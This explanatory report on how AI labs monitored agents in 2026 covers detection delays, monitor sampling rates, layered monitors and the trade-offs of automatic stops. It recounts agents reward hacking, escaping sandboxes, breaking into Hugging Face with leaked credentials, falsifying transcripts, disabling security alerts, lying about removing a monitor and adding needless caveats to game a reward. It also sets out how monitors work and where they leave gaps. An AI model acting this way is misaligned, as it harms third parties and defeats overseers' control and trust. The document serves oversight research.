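Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that automated monitoring covered "a large majority" of internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and that people audited a small subset. The monitoring was offline, meaning it took place after the agent had acted.

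A second risk report, in August, broke coverage down by type of traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, gives these rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Model's output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Model's output only | 5% |
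| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The middle column matters as much as the last because a monitor that reads only the output can see an agent claim that the tests passed, but not the test results that the agent received as input. About half of the text from agent software reached the monitor that reads both input and output.

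At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a hack that consists of one tool call has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If an agent made 100 suspicious calls and Anthropic sampled each independently, the monitor would have an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 99.9%, which covers internal coding traffic, whereas Anthropic's table covers traffic of every kind. OpenAI's figure also left out the evaluations in which the Hugging Face attack began. A fair comparison would need the share of activity that each company monitors in each type of use, which GovAI recommends publishing.

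Human reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI have similar workloads. Anthropic's system passes about 50 trajectories a week to its researchers, and OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months average about 46 a week. This may be a coincidence, but companies have to set alert thresholds that their reviewers can keep up with, so the number of alerts may reflect the reviewers' capacity more than the number of hacks.

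An incident at Anthropic shows why a small gap in monitoring coverage can matter. The company neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, people discovered the problem because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company can't confirm this without a record. In such a case, detection latency depends entirely on how soon someone notices the damage.

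The August report covers events up to 15 July, as thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes, so its rates were already out of date by the end of August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It had also built a real-time classifier for internal cybersecurity evaluations. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

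Anthropic also gives a rare indication of how long reward hacking lasted before the company acted, though the case comes from training. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that hadn't yet learned these habits. Going back to an earlier version reverses the effects of a delay in training, though the developer loses the computation, but it doesn't reverse the effects of code that employees have already put to use.

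Google DeepMind has published less about its results. In June 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) named coverage, recall and time-to-response as the company's main measures of monitoring, but gave no values for them. It described a prototype that reviewed coding agents' trajectories after the fact and had analysed a million tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google had built monitors into agents it used internally and was still improving the monitors' quality, coverage and efficiency.

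Google DeepMind is more specific about how much delay it would accept. Shah and Flynn would allow delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions if someone repairs any damage quickly. For the most dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, they want a monitor to block the action before it happens. Google has also used its findings to build a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark, so that it can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they arise. Most reward hacks in coding would probably qualify for delayed review, at least until someone relies on the false result.

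## May to August 2026: two cases found by people outside OpenAI

Twice in spring and summer 2026, OpenAI's agents set up message boards without permission and used them to share answers and ways to cheat. One board was on a public German wiki. The other was on a server inside OpenAI, and agents that used it later broke into Hugging Face. Both cases happened during training runs or evaluations, not in production, and people outside OpenAI were the first to make them public.

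### The German wiki

The first group's task was to find information on the web. The agents had permission to read pages but not to write on them, as Clark explains in *Import AI 472* (2026). They found a way to write anyway, and did so on DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

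*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed nine days later, on 2 June, and cleaned up what looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator could only delete pages. On 19 June the agents noticed that someone was deleting them in alphabetical order, so they started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

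Four researchers found the posts in late August, according to TechSpot. After the Hugging Face attack, they had searched the open web for traces of AI agents and asked Kimi K3, an open model, where to look. They published their report on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first noticed the posts. They reconstructed about 18,000 posts, signed with 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents may be different.

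Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' messages included tips for cheating on evaluation tasks, and some contained answers. Willison infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit, so an answer left on the wiki could save the next agent a search. An agent that copies the answer scores well without retrieving anything, which is reward hacking. A post that links to a useful page is closer to ordinary collaboration, although the agents had no permission to post. The total of 18,000 includes every kind of message, so it isn't a count of hacks.

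It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew. Willison quotes a Reuters report of 4 September, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. He presumes OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean someone there knew much earlier. But outsiders could not distinguish a shutdown from a test that had simply ended. OpenAI took about a month or less to detect the incident if Willison is right, and perhaps three months if officials first learned of the posts in August.

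OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September. It had not disclosed the case because it had already shared similar ones, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters' sources also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

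The wiki may be one of many affected sites. By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the cases were small, much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

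The second case began in training and continued in ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. An ExploitGym agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they left each other messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' systems have, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its misbehaviour monitors were not running either.

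Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the server |
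| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the server down. OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it, which erases the message board |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet at 00:06 and have a new message board by 16:01 |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
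| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, with the first confirmed leak of internal data at 04:38 on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters for a slightly wider window, the weekend of 18 and 19 July, when employees found the first clues in internal logs. OpenAI's list of events has no entry for 18 July.

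OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face partly by chance. While investigating the alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the case in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Without Hugging Face's investigation, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn where its agents had been.

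### How long was the delay?

The answer depends on which event starts the clock.

| Starting point | Until the alert on 19 July | Until OpenAI began stopping runs |
|---|---|---|
| First message-board note, 12 May | 67 days 19 hours | 68 days 1 hour |
| Administrator access, 26 June | 22 days 16 hours | 22 days 21 hours |
| Internet access, 8 July | 11 days 12 hours | 11 days 18 hours |
| New message board, 8 July | 10 days 20 hours | 11 days 2 hours |
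| First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days 7 hours | 8 days 13 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | about 3 days | about 3 days |

The fairest date from which to measure detection of reward hacking in the July evaluation is 8 July, when agents were already discussing how to obtain flags without solving their tasks. Measured from then, detection took about 11 days. Hugging Face would reasonably count from 11 July, when the harm to it began. The figure of nearly ten weeks covers the whole history of the behaviour, including training runs in which no one attacked Hugging Face.

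The end of the delay is also uncertain, because the alert on 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. If detection means knowing that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it came on 20 July, about nine days after the first leak.

The attack lasted about two days and ended six days before OpenAI's alert. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July, so the interruption time for the wider misbehaviour was much longer.

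OpenAI had also received an alert on 27 June, within a day of the agents gaining administrator access. Responders identified the message board, but staff let the run continue, and it went on until the server failed a week later. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication, although one of its teams had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A faster monitor would not have helped if people had dismissed its alert in the same way.

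### METR's August investigation

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days working at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

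OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The investigators confirmed much of what happened between 8 and 13 July, but because of these limits they did not check how OpenAI detected it. The delays calculated above therefore rest mostly on the company's own records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

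OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, partly because sandboxes had reset, and an unknown share ended too early. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones. Some agents had also exchanged files through other services.

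The agents had falsified some of the transcripts. In at least 96 of them, about 7% of the total, a recorded tool call or its output differs from what happened. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler cases. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

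Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. The agents searched and summarised the transcripts and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest, and they did not notice some errors for a while. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and files depend largely on searches for fixed patterns of text, so they are more trustworthy than conclusions about why the agents in the incident acted as they did.

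### Why the attack counts as reward hacking

ExploitGym's creators estimate that in about 30–40% of the target programs, the intended flaw can't yield the flag, so those tasks have no honest solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task the models had never solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

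*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a cheat for every task within four hours. They could work out a flag without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent the following days trying to fool this check. Some tried to swap their target program for an easier one, some tried to alter their transcripts, and others looked for ways to tamper with the grading.

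The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions, since many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task, so the attack was an attempt at reward hacking.

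OpenAI says the attack also did nothing to improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. A monitor that looked only for inflated scores would therefore have missed the attack.

Brad Knox and co-authors argue that the scoring gave no extra penalty for being caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a faked solution has a 5% chance of getting past the scorer. An agent with an impossible task gets 0 points if it gives up or is caught, so cheating is the better choice because it earns 0.05 points on average. If the scorer deducted 1 point for getting caught, cheating would average 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points, and the agent would do better to give up.

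The message board supports this argument. Agents believed that once a worked-out flag appeared in their transcript, the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next. Other agents therefore recruited agents in this position for risky experiments, and one recruiter told such an agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss". But the evaluation didn't update the model's weights, so the missing penalty could only have affected behavior through habits from training or the agents' own reasoning about the score.

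A penalty could also backfire in training, because a model may learn to hide its plans from the monitor, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025. The alternative is to reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and OpenAI says it is making wider use of graders that do this. In the example, even 0.1 points for reporting an impossible task would be more than the 0.05 from cheating.

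### Rival readings of the motive

Some of the people closest to the incident say the agents were simply working on a task. OpenAI said early on that the models had acted only to solve the evaluation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

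Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that AI systems have cheated on benchmarks for years but argues that describing the incident as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. The agents' reasoning gives this view some support. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. A few refused, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical", so the pressure of an impossible task didn't lead every agent to take part.

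Neither reading fully explains why the agents helped one another. Some took down their own target programs to test an idea for the group, although they would almost certainly fail their task if the idea didn't work. An agent that gives up its score for others isn't hacking its own reward, so reward hacking explains how the project began better than why so many agents joined. Wijk and colleagues attribute part of the cooperation to a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings.

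### What this means for a monitor that reads one agent at a time

Such a monitor would probably have raised an alarm. Unlike the agents at the invented support desk, whose individual records looked innocent, these agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted in its reasoning that the group was attacking a third party with a leaked login token. There were also 700 attackers, so a monitor with only a 1% chance of catching each one would have had a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, if its errors were independent. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

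But that weak monitor would have flagged about seven of 700 agents. A reviewer could easily treat the alerts as separate cases of an agent straying from its task, and stop only those seven runs.

Some of the records would also be misleading on their own. If an agent took down its own target program because another agent had asked it to, and didn't write down why, it might look as though it had broken its task by accident. A single coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 trajectories at random, and nine contained work that traced back to this coordinator.

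A monitor also has to check where an instruction came from. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it. The Newsroom America item about coding agents that copied an accepted shortcut reported a similar figure, 94%, but on much weaker evidence.

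Stopping individual agents would not have removed what they had learned. The agent that started the main board was running low on budget when a second agent with the same task appeared, so it handed over its notes and the second agent took charge of the research. OpenAI's rebuild of the server wiped the first board, but agents had a new one about 19 hours after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the first board existed. On 20 July, responders stopped the runs and also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

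Reading all the records together would have revealed the group, but even the investigators needed days and a large budget to do that afterwards. Counting messages or edits takes much less time and money. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 supposedly isolated agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Similarly, the wiki received thousands of edits even though almost nobody used it. A program could flag either pattern without judging what any agent intended. Such a program would be less useful at the support desk, where the three agents are allowed to share a memory and fill it with messages every day in their ordinary work.

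## September and October 2026: alerts within minutes, and what stops the agent

When OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation in July 2026, no misbehaviour monitor was running, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice. By October the company had extended its monitors from employees' coding sessions to training runs and evaluations. On 29 October it reported that the extended system had raised an alert after 15 minutes in a live training run and after 30 minutes in a replay of the July incident. Both figures are self-reported, and much less is public about how quickly the agent stops after an alert.

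According to Diario TI, the system covers every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November 2026, the date of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in all internal deployments that use tools.

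### Four layers, from cheap to expensive

OpenAI runs cheap checks on these agents' activity first and uses expensive ones only on activity that looks suspicious. Having a large model read everything the agents do would cost a lot.

| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
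| 1. Reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious activity |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's whole history, plus the results of code that the investigator runs in isolation | Cases that still look serious |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records | Alerts for a person |

Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit reports how much each layer costs or filters out, so the following numbers are invented to show how the savings arise. Suppose the agents produce 100,000 stretches of activity in a day and the probes flag 3,000. The random sample adds 5% of the other 97,000, or 4,850, so the reviewer reads 7,850. If it dismisses 99% of those, about 79 go to an investigating agent. If each investigation costs as much as 50 reviews, the reviewer and the investigating agent together cost as much as about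 11,800 reviews, instead of the 100,000 needed to review everything.

In this example, more than half of the reviewer's work comes from the random sample. The sample is much better at finding repeated hacks than isolated ones. A hack that the probes missed has a 5% chance of being in the sample if it occurs in one run, and a 90% chance of appearing at least once if it occurs in 45 runs.

The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, so it can compare the action with the agent's instructions. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to the prompt, which it had optimised for Sol.

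An investigating agent can also look up an evaluation's purpose, which helps prevent false alarms in a test like ExploitGym, where the tested agent's task is to break into the target program and nothing else. The last layer's network records provide evidence that the tested agent's transcript may lack. Some agents in the July incident had falsified their transcripts, but a connection to an outside server could still appear in a network log.

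In August, OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the process it watches. The share probably varies between types of work. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, because of the probes' sensitivity, and go straight to the reviewer. That work therefore reaches the reviewer without first passing through a filter that needs little computing power.

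### How long a hack waits for the reviewer

For frontier training and Codex, the reviewer checks the record at the end of each turn, when the agent hands back control. It also checks whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

The second check matters most for long jobs. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the monitor that OpenAI used until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that it ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act.

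Suppose an agent runs overnight and fills its context window every two hours. If it rewrites a test ten minutes after one summary, the reviewer won't check that action until the next summary, 1 hour 50 minutes later. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this traffic, which would cut the wait to 20 minutes. The agent would then need four times as many reviews, each of which could raise a false alarm.

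Shorter intervals can't prevent the first harmful action, though. OpenAI's monitoring of training is asynchronous, so the agent keeps acting while the monitor runs. Even a check every minute would limit only later actions.

### The September case

In September, an agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A machine without web access can sometimes still look up names, and those lookups can carry small amounts of text in and out. Business Today attributes the agent's access to a misconfiguration.

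OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, responders did not begin stopping runs until 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert.

The September run's stop time is harder to establish. Business Today reports that the run was still under way while the team investigated, so the agent had not stopped when the alert arrived. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. The Tribune reports that this pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on about 20 September. The Press Trust of India dates the escape to 20 September and reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run.

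The stop therefore probably came within a day or so of the escape. None of these accounts gives exact times, so the delay could have been twenty minutes or twenty hours, and an agent with internet access can do much more in twenty hours.

The press accounts of the September case describe only an escape, so it isn't clear whether it was also reward hacking. The title of OpenAI's report on the case, which Diario TI lists, describes the agent as reaching an external chatbot. This was also a reward hack if the agent was trying to get the chatbot to solve a task meant to test the agent's own ability.

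An escape may also be easier to detect than a typical reward hack. Traffic from a supposedly isolated machine to an outside server is suspicious whatever the agent intended, while an edited test file looks like ordinary work until a monitor compares it with the task. The 15-minute figure is therefore weak evidence about how quickly OpenAI would notice an agent that rewrote its tests.

### What an alert changes in training

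An alert about a training run doesn't stop the model from learning the flagged behaviour. OpenAI leaves the flagged attempt in the training data and doesn't change its reward, because penalising it could teach the model to hide its plans. A hack that the grader wrongly accepted still gets the full reward, and training keeps reinforcing it until someone repairs the task or pauses the run.

That decision can depend more on a trend than on any single alert. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, describes how the company tracks its monitors' flags during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. One flagged attempt in 1,000 might be a false alarm or an isolated hack. If the rate rises to 20 in 1,000 over a few hundred updates, training is probably reinforcing the behaviour.

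For this kind of reward hacking, the delay that matters is the time between the first hack and the task's repair. A monitor might flag the first example in 15 minutes, but the developer might need several days to recognise a pattern and find the loophole. OpenAI has not published a figure for the full delay.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from July. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune, OpenAI believes its responders could have interrupted the agents well before they reached external services.

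A recording is a reasonable way to time the first alert, because nothing the agents did before that alert depended on the monitor. It can't show what would have happened afterward, because responders might have stopped the evaluation or let it run, as staff did after the real alert of 27 June.

| | July incident | Replay of July | September case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Evaluation | Recording of the evaluation | Training |
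| From escape to alert | 11 days 12 hours | About 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| From alert to human review | Not given | Not tested | 3 minutes |
| From alert to first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | Not tested | Not given |

The replay figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, which puts the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face more than three days after the agents reached the internet. An alert half an hour after they got out would have come about 76 hours before the leak. OpenAI's figure of "more than 30 hours" is consistent with that, but surprisingly low. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape or to an earlier stage of the attack.

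OpenAI had said in August that the monitoring it had by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The October figure could be the same result stated more precisely, so this doesn't show that the monitors improved between August and October.

The replay also tests the system on an incident OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of what happened in July, so it could have studied what those agents did before the test. The September case is better evidence in this respect because the monitors had to detect it as it happened.

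### Who is paged

OpenAI's most urgent alerts go to its security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. But false alarms are too common for OpenAI to page people around the clock for every kind of work.

| Traffic | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|
| Frontier training | At any hour |
| Other monitored internal traffic | During working hours |
| Internal Codex use | Never, because paging is switched off |

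The September case came from frontier training, so the alert could page someone at any hour. If the Press Trust of India's date is right, the case happened on a Sunday, which makes the three-minute response more impressive.

An evaluation like the one in July would apparently belong in the second row. The agents first reached the internet at 00:06 UTC, which is 17:06 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. If the 30 minutes the monitor took in the replay are counted from then, the alert would have come at 17:36 local time. With hypothetical paging hours of 09:00 to 17:30 there, the page would have gone out at 09:00 the next morning (16:00 UTC). That is almost 16 hours after the agents first reached the internet, and one minute before the real agents had their new message board running. Colleagues elsewhere might have covered the evening, and even with the delay, responders would have had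 more than two days before the first confirmed leak.

The third row covers much of the ordinary reward hacking that OpenAI's staff might encounter. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test for an employee, the monitor may flag it without paging anyone. The case would probably go to the system's alignment investigator, because the security investigator looks for incidents such as sandbox escapes.

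This choice is defensible if someone will review the work before release, but less so if the agent's result goes straight into use, because a false result may spread before a researcher reads the flag.

### Pausing without waiting for a person

OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. At present, the agent keeps running if nobody responds to the alert.

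The rule would limit how long an agent can keep working after a hack. Suppose a hack happens just after a check, the next check comes 30 minutes later, and the alert takes another 15 minutes. If nobody responds, the pause takes effect 30 minutes after that, so the agent works for at most 75 minutes after the hack. This limit applies only if the monitor recognises the hack and rates it as critical. A responder who wrongly dismisses the alert also cancels the pause.

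OpenAI had already built a monitor that could automatically pause employees' sessions with its long-running model. An employee whose session is paused has a reason to check it promptly. A large training run has no such user, so OpenAI needs either someone on call or a rule for what happens when nobody responds to an alert.

Stopping the right process can be difficult because an evaluation may involve hundreds of agents on many machines, and some may have started further processes. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which the company's *Safety* page lists as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

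A version of the monitor can also pause conversations in production. It covers customers' use of tools with models that cross the critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't routinely send these cases to its own human reviewers, but business customers can arrange to have alerts sent automatically to their own systems.

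OpenAI's monitor covers requests with tools sent through the Responses API, but it doesn't cover Chat Completions, the other interface developers can use to connect their software to OpenAI's models. If two companies ran the same agent on the same model through different interfaces, the monitor could therefore pause only one of them. The monitor may also have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data. Diario TI doesn't report how many customer conversations the monitor has paused or how many of those pauses were justified.

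### Agents that switched off the alarm

Responding quickly to alerts only helps if the alerts arrive. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases from October, both in internal deployment.

On 3 October, an employee asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from feedback that colleagues had posted on Slack. Its instructions were not to send any messages about the task. The agent applied this to the automatic notifications for OpenAI's security team and disabled them. Three days later, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed OpenAI's monitoring system from a program it was migrating to a new setup, then told the user that it had not disabled the system.

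In the first case, the agent seems to have read an instruction too broadly. The second is more worrying because of the false statement, although that alone doesn't establish that the agent wanted to avoid being monitored. OpenAI is investigating whether its agents tend to evade monitoring and is making the monitors harder to disable. Neither case is clearly reward hacking, since Engadget doesn't mention any score that the agents raised. Engadget also doesn't report how long either change lasted before someone noticed.

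Both cases would also defeat an automatic pause that depends on an unanswered alert, because the 30 minutes start only when an alert is sent. One solution is for the monitor to send a regular signal that it is working, and for a separate system to stop the agent if the signal ends. The agent must not be able to edit that separate system. This adds false stops, because a monitor can also fail for ordinary technical reasons.

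### Checks that run before the action

A check before an action makes the agent wait for permission, so a harmful command that the check catches never runs and does no damage. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a widely available example.

Claude Code normally asks the user before it takes an action that could cause damage. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of these requests. People who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests, and some users turn them off. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model decides instead of the user.

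The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. If the first stage blocks an action, the second reasons about it at more length and can overrule the block. This keeps the delay short for most actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action.

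Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff's use. The first stage alone would have mistakenly blocked 8.5% of them, but using both stages reduced this to 0.4%. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real overreaching agent actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Because the sample of real actions is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The test results are self-reported and describe the March version.

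If 0.4% of checks wrongly block an action and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 checked actions has an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block. At 8.5%, the chance is almost 99%. To limit the disruption from mistaken blocks, Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block and look for a safer method. The system brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. However, the agent may instead look for a way around the block, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split up an authentication token.

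Auto mode is meant to catch actions the user didn't authorise, such as deleting something the agent was never asked to touch, rather than reward hacking. Agents can edit files inside the user's project without a classifier check, because the user can review and undo those changes later. The classifier would therefore not check an agent's rewrite of a failing test in the project, and the 17% miss rate doesn't cover such cases.

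A company could add its own check for known hacks, such as requiring approval for any edit to a test file. That would catch the rewritten test before it was accepted, but it would also delay every agent that has good reason to update a test. At the hypothetical support desk described earlier, a similar check would stop an agent from closing a ticket as a duplicate unless it had opened both tickets. This would take almost no extra work, since the log already records which tickets the agent opened.

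### What a false stop costs

Whether to stop an agent automatically depends on how often the alerts are right and on what a mistake costs in each direction. If p is the share of alerts that are real, H is the harm that a justified stop prevents and C is the cost of a false stop, an automatic stop is worthwhile on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If one alert in ten is real, an automatic stop is worthwhile only when the damage from a real case (H) is more than nine times the cost of a false stop (C). If a false stop in a coding session wastes $50 of an employee's time, a real case would have to do more than $450 of damage. Deleting a customer database would easily do that much, but rewriting a test on an unreleased branch may not if a colleague will review the code anyway.

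In training, a pause costs more but can also prevent more harm. Suppose an idle cluster costs $50,000 an hour and a false alarm at night leaves it paused for eight hours, at a cost of $400,000. If one alert in ten is real, there are nine false alarms for each real alert, so pausing for a real one must prevent more than $3.6 million of harm to be worthwhile. A reward hack that spoils three days of training on this cluster would cost $3.6 million, so pausing would only break even. Anthropic discarded the same amount of training, three days, in February after Mythos Preview learned to game a reward for honesty.

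Automatic pauses cost less when someone is on call at night to review them, even though the pauses exist partly for times when nobody answers. If that person can dismiss a false alarm in 20 minutes, the pause costs about $17,000 and is worthwhile when it prevents more than about $150,000 of harm. But if nine alerts in ten are false, people on call will spend most of their nights dismissing false alarms, which is why OpenAI restricts round-the-clock paging to frontier training.

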